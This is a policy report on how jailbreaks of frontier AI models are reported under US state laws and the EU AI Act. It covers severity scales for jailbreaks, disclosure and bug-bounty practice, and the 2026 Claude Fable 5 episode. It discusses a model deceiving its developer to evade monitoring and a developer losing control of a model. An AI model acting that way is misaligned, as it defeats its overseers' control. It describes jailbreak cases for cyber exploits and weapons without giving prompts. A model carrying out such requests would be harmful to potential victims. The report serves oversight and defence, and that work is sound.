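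California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers four kinds of event: someone stealing or tampering with a model's weights, causing death or injury; a catastrophic risk materialising and causing harm; the developer losing control of a model, causing death or injury; and a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) contain the same list.

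A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user.

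Suppose an outside tester finds a universal jailbreak that gets Tarn 2 to explain how to make a chemical weapon. Nobody has been hurt, so none of the three laws requires Tarn to report it. Now suppose a criminal uses the jailbreak to start making a weapon, and the police arrest him before he can use the weapon. On a literal reading, that isn't an incident either, because the weapon hasn't caused any harm.

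The laws do require a developer to tell the authorities within 24 hours if a "critical safety incident" poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But a planned attack that hasn't yet harmed anyone doesn't clearly meet the definition of such an incident. Tarn would presumably call the police anyway, though a law on incident reporting probably shouldn't leave that decision to the company.

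Tarn would have to report the attack if the criminal carried it out and injured 60 people, but its duty would be less clear if he injured three. Tarn's lawyers could argue that a risk of mass casualties never materialised, and a regulator could answer that the same risk had materialised on a smaller scale.

Jailbreaks for cyberattacks fit the definition even less well. The definition covers a cyberattack only if a model carries it out without meaningful human supervision. If a criminal jailbroke Tarn 2 and directed it at every step, the law might not cover the attack, even if it caused $1 billion in damage, unless a court decided that a jailbroken model had evaded its developer's control.

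Deception of the developer is the only one of the four kinds that requires no harm. A model that deceives Tarn may therefore trigger a report sooner than a user who gets weapons instructions from it. A regulator could try to classify some jailbreaks as deception of the developer, for example if a user got the model to disguise its answers from Tarn's monitoring. Tarn could reply that the user, not the model, deceived it. Deception wouldn't count if it happened in a red-teaming exercise designed to provoke it.

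### What the public sees and what officials see

All three state laws require large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, apply safeguards and respond to incidents. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results, which they can do in a system card. None of the laws requires a failure rate, from tests or from real use, and a jailbreak found three months after release doesn't by itself require a new report.

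| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Developers publish** | A safety framework, and a report on each new model | The same | The same, plus a redacted audit report every year | Summaries of their framework and model reports, where necessary |
| **Officials only** | Incident reports within 15 days, and summaries of risks from the company's own use of its models | The same, but incident reports within 72 hours | The same as New York | Full model reports, and reports of serious incidents |
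| **Developers may redact** | Trade secrets, and details that could harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security | The same | The same | Details that would weaken safeguards or reveal commercial secrets |
| **Applies from** | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 for incident reports, January 2028 for frameworks and audits | August 2025 |
| **Is a jailbreak an incident before it causes harm?** | No | No | No | No, but it may require a new risk assessment |

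The law firm Goodwin (2025) reports that California's governor signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025. New York later amended its RAISE Act, bringing it closer to California's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The insurance publisher IRMI gives the New York Act's starting date as January 1, 2027. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology laws, records that the governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. The Illinois Act sets no separate starting date for incident reports, but Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments, lists them as due from January 2027.

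Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois's 72-hour reporting deadline is much shorter than California's 15 days. The difference matters little for jailbreaks, because most of them don't trigger either deadline.

Developers that redact a published document must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. A large developer could therefore publish an overall failure rate but black out the rates for chemical weapons, and readers would at least know it had done so.

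Incident reports are exempt from public-records laws in California, New York and Illinois, so journalists can't obtain them by request. Instead, officials in each state must send legislators and the governor an annual report with anonymised totals. California's reports start in January 2027 and New York's in January 2028, and Illinois's first is due by January 2029. If California's first report gives a total of zero, officials will have reviewed no incident that met the definition, but users could still have jailbroken frontier models thousands of times in the same period.

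New York and Illinois officials may include anything else they consider relevant to the safety of frontier models, so they could publish jailbreak totals if developers were willing to supply them.

Members of the public can report incidents to the same offices. Officials must review reports from developers but are not required to review those from the public. An outside researcher would also have to explain why a jailbreak qualified as a critical safety incident, which would be difficult if it hadn't hurt anyone.

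### How existing duties could reach jailbreak statistics

Even when a developer publishes jailbreak figures voluntarily, all three laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. They make an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Suppose Quill knew that its monitoring missed most jailbreaks, but advertised its count of 50 as proof that its model was safe against weapons misuse. The number would be accurate, but a regulator could reasonably call the claim misleading. In New York and Illinois, the penalty for a large developer can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

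The rule could discourage companies from publishing anything, but it is easy to satisfy. Quill would only have to say that its count covers detected cases and that it doesn't know how many it missed.

Large developers must also follow their own frameworks. If Tarn promised in its framework to estimate successful jailbreaks every quarter, it would be legally required to do so. In Illinois, an independent auditor would check each year whether it had. The auditor can see the unredacted versions of everything Tarn publishes, can't have a financial interest in the company, and can't receive a fee that depends on the result. Tarn must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving the report.

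That makes the Illinois audit the most promising way to get a trustworthy figure under current US law. But developers decide what to promise, and the auditor has less to check when they promise less. Illinois officials receive redacted copies too, so in some cases only the auditor and the company would know the full result.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act sets a much lower threshold for harm than the American laws. An incident is "serious" under the Act if it leads, directly or indirectly, to a single death, serious harm to someone's health, or serious damage to property or the environment. Serious disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights also count, so the harm doesn't have to be physical. If a jailbreak of Tarn 2 led to an attack that seriously injured three people, Tarn would probably have to report it in Europe, even if it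 could dispute its duty to report in California. A jailbreak that has led to none of the harms in the definition isn't a serious incident.

Developers can voluntarily sign the code of practice to show how they comply with the Act. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, based its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) mainly on the code. In this sample policy, an imaginary developer reports serious incidents within deadlines that depend on their severity. The developer also gives the EU's AI Office a detailed report on each model and publishes summaries as necessary.

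The sample policy also covers some events that haven't yet hurt anyone. The developer repeats its full risk assessment whenever something materially changes its decision that a risk is acceptable, or the assumptions behind that decision. If Tarn had released Tarn 2 on the assumption that its safeguards would block help with chemical weapons, a universal jailbreak could undermine that assumption. Tarn would then have to reassess the risk and might have to update its report to the AI Office. METR doesn't present its sample as an authoritative reading of the code, and a company could argue that it had expected some jailbreaks. Still, this reassessment is the clearest way any of these regimes could bring a jailbreak to officials' attention before anyone used it to cause harm.

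The public would learn much less than the officials. Under METR's sample policy, Tarn would monitor Tarn 2's effects after release and give outside evaluators access to versions with minimal safeguards, but it would publish only summaries. The policy does not require Tarn to publish the number of jailbreaks.

### Extending the duty to report

Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the US transparency laws passed so far wouldn't cover the recent incidents with OpenAI's agents. He thinks voluntary disclosure has limits and would prefer that legislators expand the laws. A jailbreak that has done no damage is even further from the current definitions than those incidents, since the laws at least mention models that deceive their developers.

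Legislators could add universal jailbreaks for weapons of mass harm to the list of reportable incidents, but the Frontier Model Forum's warning that broad definitions would bury the serious cases applies here. FAR.AI's expert found 385 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, many of which may have been variations on the same few ideas. If xAI had to report each one separately within 72 hours, officials would receive hundreds of reports about what might be a handful of weaknesses.

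A quarterly summary would suit jailbreaks better. California, New York and Illinois already require large developers to send officials summaries of the risks from using their models internally, by default every three months. Legislators could extend that duty to confirmed universal jailbreaks in released models. Developers would group the jailbreaks by underlying weakness, estimate the number of successful uses and explain how they made the estimate. Officials could then add anonymised totals to the annual reports they already have to write. Developers would still need to immediately report any jailbreak that someone was using to plan an attack, and the 24-hour rule could cover these cases if legislators dropped the requirement that harm occur first.

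## How the severity of a jailbreak is judged

In June 2026, the US government had to judge how dangerous a jailbreak was before anyone had used it to cause harm, and it had no agreed scale for severity. CNAS recounts that within days of Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5, officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken the model, apparently extracting information useful for cyberattacks. When Anthropic didn't immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using the model, the first time the US had used export controls on an AI model.

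Resilient Cyber's newsletter article on severity scores, *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, says the order was issued on June 12 and also covered Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time. The government lifted the order on June 30.

The two sides described the jailbreak in ways that were hard to compare. The administration said it came from a "highly credible trusted partner." Anthropic called it "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and said it had received only "verbal evidence." Both accounts could be true, since a credible source can report a narrow jailbreak. Neither shows how much the jailbreak would have helped an attacker.

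According to Resilient Cyber, Amazon's researchers had allegedly got Fable 5 to find software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and its own Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstrations. An attacker would gain little from jailbreaking Fable 5 to get something Haiku would also provide. Anthropic called the case borderline and said that people who defend computer systems routinely do this kind of work.

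This is a good argument about the demonstrations, but a technique that got Fable 5 to do ordinary work might also have got it to do work that no other model could. To find out, testers would have to try the same technique on tasks that Haiku and GPT-5.5 fail.

A response can also break a developer's rules without adding much danger. In a list published after the suspension, Anthropic classifies exploit writing as "high-risk dual use", work that security professionals do every day but that Fable 5's classifiers should block for now. If Fable 5 did write working exploits, the jailbreak got past a safeguard that mattered to Anthropic, even if Haiku could have written the same code.

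The end of the suspension didn't settle the dispute. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, and government testers confirmed the result. That is evidence that the fix worked, but not of how much damage the jailbreak could have done in early June.

### Anthropic's draft scale

When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back, it proposed a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale so that developers and governments could discuss jailbreaks in the same terms. The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak's level depends on its scores on four axes.

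**Capability gain** is how much a successful jailbreak adds to the tools and information an attacker already has. The top score of 4 is for output that matches an expert's work or greatly speeds it up, and that would have severe consequences if misused. Unreliable output lowers the score. If Tarn 2 listed 100 supposed flaws in a program and only five were real, the attacker would still need an expert to identify them. A jailbreak that scores zero on this axis is rated CJS-0, regardless of its other qualities.

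**Breadth** is the number of distinct attack tasks the technique works on. A jailbreak that helps with only a single software flaw scores zero.

**Ease of weaponization** is how little effort someone who already has the technique needs to turn it into a working attack. It concerns skill with language models, while capability gain concerns skill in hacking. A jailbreak that is useful to expert hackers but very awkward to operate could therefore score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization.

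**Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique in the first place.

Anthropic adds the four scores to get a severity level. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of the company's examples. A publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many attack tasks is rated CJS-4, while getting a model to produce a harmless database attack from common tutorials is rated CJS-0.

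Graders can raise the calculated level but can't lower it. They might raise it because a jailbreak has no quick fix, or because it becomes more dangerous when combined with other unfixed flaws. A single output can also justify a higher level. For example, a narrow jailbreak that revealed one unknown, critical flaw in software used by millions would score nothing for breadth, so the sum would be too low for the danger.

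The rule stops Tarn from calculating that a jailbreak is critical and then deciding to call it high. But Tarn's staff choose the four scores, and they could get the same result by giving the jailbreak a 3 for capability gain instead of a 4. Outsiders would have a better chance of noticing this if Tarn published the scores as well as the level.

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, would have rated as severe. The same jailbreak today would rate CJS-0, because every security scanner already detects the flaw. The model does the same thing in both cases, but only the 2021 attacker gains something that other tools couldn't provide.

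### Two other sets of criteria

CNAS proposed its own four axes on June 26, while Fable 5 was still offline. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework, with comments open until December 21. Tom's Hardware reports that the forum advises against relying on the framework in the meantime. Kumari writes in *Explained* that the forum plans to test it against different jailbreaks.

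| What graders assess | Anthropic | Frontier Model Forum | CNAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker gains | Capability gain | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many kinds of request it works on | Breadth | Capability scope | Universality |
| Whether it lasts through long tasks | No separate axis | No separate axis | Depth |
| How easy it is to use | Ease of weaponization | Ease of deployment | Partly under diffusion |
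| How easily others can get it | Discoverability | Ease of discovery | Diffusion |
| Result | CJS-0 to CJS-4 | Low to critical | A description on each axis |

CNAS's extra axis, depth, separates jailbreaks that work for one exchange from those that last through a conversation or a long task the model carries out using software tools. This matters for cyberattacks, which usually take many steps. Extending a jailbreak to longer tasks can also take more work, as it did for the UK AI Security Institute with Fable 5. Anthropic's scale would probably reflect some of the difference in depth under capability gain or ease of weaponization, but readers couldn't identify it from the total alone.

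CNAS also wants the government to judge severity. The two federal bodies that received reports would try variants of each jailbreak and test whether it worked on other companies' models. Officials would then choose a response based on the risk, from asking for a patch to limiting access to verified users or cutting off the public. In June, the government went almost directly to the strongest of these measures while the severity was still in dispute.

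The forum scores each of its four components from 0 to 3. Capability gain and scope make up severity, while ease of deployment and discovery make up likelihood. The final rating combines severity and likelihood, and capability gain sets a floor and a ceiling for the rest. The ceiling presumably prevents a trivial jailbreak from being rated critical just because it is easy to find and use.

Tom's Hardware calls the forum's framework strikingly similar to Anthropic's scale and notes that Anthropic helped found the forum. But the top scores for capability gain may differ. Anthropic compares the jailbroken model's work with an expert's, while the forum gives a 3 when the model performs about as well as one without safeguards. Suppose Tarn's smaller model is only slightly better at hacking than existing tools, and a jailbreak removes all its safeguards. The gain would be small on Anthropic's scale,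 but the forum could give the same jailbreak a 3 if it compares the model with an unprotected version of itself.

### One jailbreak on two scales

Suppose a tester finds a new jailbreak that gets Tarn 2 to help with cyberattacks. The jailbroken model can find flaws in software and, separately, write malware. It does both at an expert's level and about as well as it could without safeguards. A novice can use the jailbreak with little effort, and the model does most of the work automatically. The tester found the jailbreak in two days using an ordinary account and has told only Tarn.

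| Axis | Anthropic's scale | The forum's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 4 | 3 |
| Breadth or scope | High | 3 |
| Ease of use | High | 3 |
| Ease of discovery, while only Tarn knows | 0 | 1 or 2 |
| Ease of discovery, after the tester publishes the technique | Top score | 3 |

The forum's four scores add up to 10 or 11 out of 12 before publication and 12 afterwards. On Anthropic's scale, the published version closely resembles Mitchell's example of a CJS-4 jailbreak. The private version gets no points for discoverability, which might lower it to CJS-3.

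The private version scores differently on the two scales because zero is defined differently on each. The forum reserves zero for jailbreaks that take a lot of money, special access or specialised infrastructure to find, and two days with an ordinary account is much easier than that. Anthropic also gives zero to a technique that a trusted reporter is keeping confidential.

Anthropic's definition is ambiguous when a secret jailbreak is easy to discover. A technique gets the top score if it is so easy to find that it might as well be public. But if the tester had found this one in ten minutes and told only Tarn, it could qualify for either the top score or zero, and a grader who wanted a low total could emphasise the tester's discretion. The forum's definition is safer, because attackers can find an easy jailbreak themselves no matter how discreet the first finder was.

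### How publication changes the score

The higher score after publication makes sense when Tarn is deciding what to fix first, since more attackers can now use the jailbreak. It makes less sense when a customer is comparing safeguards, because Tarn 2 was just as weak before publication.

Companies could also make their records look better by keeping jailbreaks secret. If Tarn required everyone who reported a jailbreak to sign a confidentiality agreement, its jailbreaks would score lower for discoverability than those of a competitor that let researchers publish. Anthropic's September system cards report no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. "Critical" may mean CJS-4, and a jailbreak could be rated below that level partly because the person who found it kept quiet.

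Reporting the forum's two categories separately can avoid this problem. In the example, the severity score stays at 6 out of 6 after publication, while the likelihood score rises from 4 or 5 to 6. Tarn could publish the severity score for customers who want to compare safeguards, and use the combined total to decide how urgently to act.

If Tarn announced that an unfixed jailbreak was very easy to discover, attackers would learn that a short search was likely to find it. Tarn could disclose the severity half immediately and the likelihood half after fixing the flaw.

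The amount of detail in a publication also affects the score. A count or a failure rate doesn't reveal the technique, so it shouldn't raise discoverability. Anthropic gives the highest discoverability score once the technique is public, so also releasing the exact prompt wouldn't raise the score, even though it would help less skilled attackers. CNAS, however, treats an openly published prompt as wider diffusion than an openly published technique.

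### Counts by severity

Once graders have assigned levels, a company can publish how many jailbreaks it confirmed at each one. Suppose Tarn and Quill report the following for a year, using the same scale and similar amounts of testing:

| Level | Tarn | Quill |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 30 | 1 |
| Medium | 8 | 1 |
| High | 2 | 1 |
| Critical | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 40 | 5 |

Tarn had eight times as many jailbreaks as Quill, but none of Tarn's was critical and most barely mattered, while two of Quill's five were critical. A customer who worries mainly about serious cyberattacks would have good reason to prefer Tarn.

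If the levels are combined into a single weighted score, the result depends heavily on the weights. Anthropic says only that each level is several times worse than the one below. If "several" means three, a low-severity jailbreak counts as 1, a medium one as 3, a high one as 9 and a critical one as 27. Tarn's total is then 72 and Quill's is 67, so Tarn looks slightly worse. If "several" means five, Tarn's total is 120 and Quill's is 281, so Quill looks much worse. Publishing the four counts separately avoids this problem and takes up hardly any more space.

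Companies should list jailbreaks rated zero separately from the rest. The forum stresses that a zero means ordinary policies and security practices are enough to deal with a jailbreak, not that it is harmless. Including hundreds of these in a total would hide the serious cases, but leaving them out would prevent anyone from checking whether a company rates too many jailbreaks as zero.

Like any count of jailbreaks, these counts still depend on how hard people looked. They may also put very different dangers at the same level. On the forum's scale, before any adjustment for capability gain, a jailbreak scored 3, 3, 3 and 1 has the same total as one scored 1, 3, 3 and 3. The first gives an attacker as much help as an unprotected model would, while the second gives only a little help but is already public.

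### Developers as graders

Developers usually grade jailbreaks in their own models, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave have already given reasons to doubt the developers' judgement. A shared scale leaves less room for disagreement because a company has to defend four specific scores instead of one general impression, but the company still has an incentive to score low.

Resilient Cyber argues that a scale owned by the companies it grades will have trouble winning trust. It would prefer the work to move to an independent body such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance and already has a draft scoring system for AI flaws. The newsletter's author discloses being a founding member of that project. The concern is still reasonable, but a greater one is that each company or regulator might adopt a different scale, and customers would again be comparing figures that don't match.

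A blind test could show whether self-grading distorts the results. Graders from Tarn, Quill and an outside body would each score the same 50 jailbreaks, half from Tarn's models and half from Quill's. If Tarn's graders gave lower scores than the outsiders to everything, they might simply be more lenient. If they gave lower scores only to jailbreaks of Tarn's models, bias would be the likely explanation. The test would also measure how often honest graders disagree, which matters because a difference of one level is supposed to represent a severalfold difference in danger.

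Even consistent scores can predict harm poorly. Anthropic modelled its proposal on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber cites research which found that using CVSS severity alone to choose which flaws to fix was no better than choosing at random. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since stopped basing federal deadlines for fixes on CVSS scores.

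One reason is that CVSS severity doesn't show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw. Security teams now combine it with other evidence, such as EPSS, which estimates the chance that someone will exploit a given flaw in the next 30 days. Jailbreak scales have nothing comparable yet. Their ratings of discoverability and ease of use are guesses about how likely misuse is, and developers could check them against their logs by recording how often people used each jailbreak after it was graded. If CVSS is any guide, the ratings might not match actual use well.

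The scores also leave out where a company has installed the model. Resilient Cyber compares a customer-service chatbot with a model that can operate a company's live systems on its own. The same jailbreak might embarrass a company using the first and shut down a company using the second. Kumari reports that Microsoft recommends judging an incident by its consequences, such as whether someone gained unauthorised access, and not by the technique alone. A developer can't do that for every customer in advance, so a bank, for example, would have to adjust a published level for its own systems. In Resilient Cyber's experience, most organisations don't make this adjustment to software scores.

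### A baseline that moves

Both Anthropic and the forum measure capability gain against what attackers can already get, so the same jailbreak becomes less severe as other tools improve. This comparison helps companies decide whether to take a product offline, because removing it achieves little if attackers can switch to something equally good.

Rating a jailbreak by what it adds to an attacker's existing options works badly for judging safeguards over time. Suppose Quill releases a model that hacks as well as Tarn 2 and has almost no safeguards. According to Tom's Hardware, the forum counts models with fewer safeguards among an attacker's existing options, so a new jailbreak that would have been critical for Tarn 2 last month might now rate zero. Tarn's record would improve without Tarn doing anything, even though potential victims would be in more danger than before.

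If both models had strong safeguards and the same jailbreak worked on each, Tarn and Quill could each say that attackers already had the other's model. The jailbreak might then score zero for both companies, although attackers had no such help before someone found it. Graders could prevent this by scoring the jailbreak once for all the models it works on, against a baseline that excludes those models. CNAS's proposal to test each jailbreak on every company's models would show graders which models it works on.

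Because the baseline moves, scores from different years also can't be reliably added or directly compared. If Tarn reports six critical jailbreaks in 2026 and two in 2027, its safeguards may have improved, or other tools may have caught up with Tarn 2, so that jailbreaks as powerful as the old ones no longer count as critical. A two-year total of eight would combine two different definitions of critical.

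Economists compare wages from different years by converting them to the prices of a single year. Tarn could similarly grade its 2027 jailbreaks twice, once against the tools of 2027 and once against those of 2026. If seven of them would have been critical by the 2026 standard, the apparent improvement came from the change in baseline. Officials could use the first set of grades to see how urgent each case was, and customers could use the second to see whether Tarn's safeguards were getting better.

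To do this, graders would need a dated list of what attackers could already do, written as specific tasks. A list of product names wouldn't be enough, because companies update and withdraw their models.

### Harms other than cyberattacks

Neither Anthropic's scale nor the forum's covers chemical or biological weapons, so neither applies to the universal jailbreak for chemical weapons that Tarn's tester found earlier. Both could also underrate a jailbreak that works in several domains, because they measure breadth only by cyberattack tasks. CNAS would give its highest universality rating to a jailbreak that worked on many requests across several domains.

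At least one published scale does cover weapons. *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) describes how the security vendor 0DIN scores jailbreaks for harms that include illicit drugs and chemical and biological threats. 0DIN scores each part of the test from 0 to 100 for how much prohibited content the model gives, and these scores contribute to an overall score from 0 to 10. A score based on content is easier to compare between years than one based on capability gain, provided the list of prohibited content stays the same. But a jailbreak could score highly for producing a dangerous procedure that an attacker could already find in a library.

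Capability gain would be difficult to measure for weapons because graders can't easily check whether the output works. They can run an exploit on a test computer and watch the result, but for a chemical weapon they would have to rely on experts' opinions of the instructions. Experts may disagree about how much written instructions would help someone who lacks materials or laboratory skill.

Low scores would also be harder to explain in public. When Anthropic argued that the June jailbreak added little, it could name other models that did the same work. A developer that gave a biological-weapons jailbreak a zero would have to show that the same help was available elsewhere, and doing so publicly could direct attackers to that help. For these harms, a developer could publish the severity level and share its reasons only with vetted reviewers.

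## Whether reporting a jailbreak gets it fixed

A severity rating does little good unless the company then fixes the jailbreak. In several known cases, companies have fixed jailbreaks that governments or trusted testers reported. Outsiders have had less success getting jailbreaks fixed. Nobody can say how typical any of these cases are, because there are no public figures on how long fixes take.

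### How coordinated disclosure works for software

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a web browser. Under coordinated disclosure, she reports it privately to the browser's maker, with enough detail for its engineers to reproduce it. They agree on an embargo, usually of a few months, during which she publishes nothing. The company writes a patch and sends it to users. Someone then publishes an advisory describing the flaw and how to get the patch, and the researcher can publish her own account and take credit.

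The embargo keeps the details from attackers until users can protect themselves. Its end date matters just as much, because without a deadline a company could leave the flaw unfixed for years. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call this arrangement a hard-won compromise between researchers and software companies.

The CERT Coordination Center, part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has acted as a go-between since 1988. It accepts reports, works with all the affected companies on fixes, helps manage the embargo and publishes advisories. A go-between is especially useful when many products share a flawed component, since one researcher could hardly track down every company that uses it. Its involvement also prevents any single company from suppressing a finding indefinitely.

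AI developers follow similar rules when they find flaws in other people's software. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers how the company reports flaws to software vendors and open-source maintainers. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* says that a human researcher generally confirms each finding before Anthropic reports it, and that the company includes a possible patch where it can. Anthropic may publish sooner if the details are already public, or wait longer if the patch is unusually hard to deploy.

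### How jailbreaks differ from software flaws

Many software flaws behave the same way every time, so engineers can check a patch by running the attack again, but a jailbreak may work on one attempt and fail on the next. If a tester reports a jailbreak that works 20% of the time and an engineer tries it five times, there is about a one-in-three chance that every attempt will fail. The engineer may then close the report as impossible to reproduce.

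Fixes can be partial too. Anthropic's new classifier for Claude Fable 5 blocks the technique reported in June more than 99% of the time. Suppose a jailbreak gets an answer from Tarn 2 in 80% of attempts, and Tarn's fix blocks 99% of the attempts that used to succeed, so the jailbreak now works 0.8% of the time. An attacker who wants 60 answers used to need about 75 attempts and now needs about 7,500, nearly all of them failures that Tarn's monitoring could detect. But if the fix always misses the same few wordings, an attacker who finds one of them can keep using it.

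A developer may also block the reported wording and leave close variants working. A tester could check for this by writing 20 variants, reporting ten to Tarn and withholding the rest. If Tarn's fix blocked all ten reported variants but only three of the withheld ones, Tarn would have blocked those prompts without fixing the weakness behind them. The tester could publish the result, three out of ten withheld variants blocked, without revealing any prompt.

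The same jailbreak can work on several companies' models, but each company has to build and test its own fix because the models are trained separately. This differs from ordinary software, where products with the same flaw often share the faulty code, so one patch may fix them all. If one company fixed a shared jailbreak in a week and another took three months, publishing the method after the first fix would put the second company's model at risk.

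The threat to publish after a deadline also works badly for jailbreaks. If a software company does nothing, the researcher can publish the details, and users can at least stop using the product. Publishing a working jailbreak for chemical weapons would mainly help attackers. Companies know this, so they have less reason to fear the deadline.

The researcher could still publish the date of her report and how often the jailbreak works now. This would embarrass a company that had done nothing, without revealing the method. Jailbreak statistics could therefore put some of the pressure on AI companies that the threat of full publication puts on software companies to fix security flaws.

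### The dispute over patching

Companies that turn away jailbreak reports often argue that a report wouldn't lead to a fix. Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, collected the reasons AI companies give in their reporting policies. Google says that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that fully preventing jailbreaks may be infeasible. OpenAI says that model safety problems are not separate flaws that engineers can fix directly. Meta excludes problems that nobody can consistently reproduce.

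Google's point about the user's own session is a poor argument about weapons, because the victims of a chemical attack may never have used the product. It makes sense for ordinary security flaws, which usually put another customer's data or account at risk.

The point about feasibility is stronger. Google has also said that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, and the UK AI Security Institute has broken every system it has tested, which suggests that nobody can yet prevent all jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave make a narrower claim, that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. Both claims could be true, just as software companies can't prevent every flaw but still patch the ones people report.

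Several reports have led to fixes. FAR.AI's *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* says its testers got past all the real-time safeguards on an OpenAI system, and OpenAI dealt with the weakness before release. In a 2025 report on its safeguards, Anthropic said it had effective remedies available for the few potentially effective jailbreaks that its bounty and other tests had found. The US government's testers confirmed Anthropic's fix for the June jailbreak. None of this shows how well the fixes worked on variants the developers hadn't seen.

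Some jailbreaks may also resist quick fixes because, as Anthropic acknowledges in its draft severity scale, they exploit one of the model's fundamental abilities.

Part of the disagreement may be about the side effects of a fix. Tarn could stop almost any jailbreak within a day by blocking every message that resembled it, but it would also block many innocent users. A claim that Tarn had fixed a jailbreak would therefore be more informative if Tarn also reported the share of unseen variants that still worked and the change in the wrongful block rate. If developers could regularly get both numbers low within a few weeks, Google's objection would be much weaker.

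### What the bounty programmes allow

Companies began paying for jailbreaks fairly recently. When Anthropic opened a bounty for them in 2024, Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) reported that developers' earlier programmes had not focused on jailbreaks. Anthropic accepted only flaws that were repeatable and could consistently produce a variety of bad outputs. A later round, announced in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, covered classifiers the company had not yet released.

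OpenAI's *Bio bug bounty* (2025) and *GPT-5 bio bug bounty* (2025) each offered $25,000 for the first prompt that got a model to answer ten questions about biology and chemistry. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut this to five questions, all about biology. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into an ongoing private programme and doubled the reward. OpenAI evidently considers some jailbreak reports worth paying for, regardless of its general policy on fixing them.

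| Programme | Who can report | Reward for a universal jailbreak | What the researcher may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology | Accepted applicants who sign a confidentiality agreement | $50,000 | In earlier rounds, no prompts, answers, findings or communications |
| Anthropic, biology | Accepted applicants who sign a confidentiality agreement | Up to $35,000 | That the programme exists and that they took part |
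| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 | Anyone | None | Their findings, after agreeing the timing with Anthropic |

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) gives accepted researchers a private list of harmful questions and free access to a model with the company's latest classifiers. Anthropic alone decides whether an answer reveals enough to earn a reward, using a grading guide it keeps internal. Researchers may not disclose a jailbreak without the company's consent, even after it is fixed.

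Some of this secrecy makes sense, for the same reasons that MLCommons keeps its attack prompts private. Even a "resolved" jailbreak may need to stay private, because variants of it might still work. But this only justifies withholding the prompt, and the agreements restrict much more than that. For example, a researcher who reported a jailbreak in March and found it still working in September would need permission to mention either date.

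Under the programme's terms, however, Anthropic can share or publish anything participants submit, indefinitely, for safety research and related purposes. It could therefore publish how long its fixes take without asking participants for permission.

The cyber programme is much closer to ordinary coordinated disclosure. Researchers don't have to sign a confidentiality agreement, and according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, they are explicitly free to report the same jailbreak to other affected companies. But the programme pays nothing and covers only one type of harm in one model.

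Strict terms may also put off good researchers. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, has asked why anyone would sign such an agreement to tell a company what is wrong with its product, especially when the company may not pay. Users of the forum Hacker News largely criticized OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty for similar reasons. One said the work was in their field but that signing was a lot to ask. Forum comments are weak evidence of how many skilled people stay away. The companies could measure this better by comparing how many researchers they accept with how many then sign.

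Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, the company formerly called xAI, exclude jailbreaks from their bounties. Google relies on its products' feedback tools, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, or fill in a legal form that comes with no promise of action. Neither option lets a user explain the method behind a jailbreak or find out what happened to the report. SpaceXAI directs people to an email address for safety problems.

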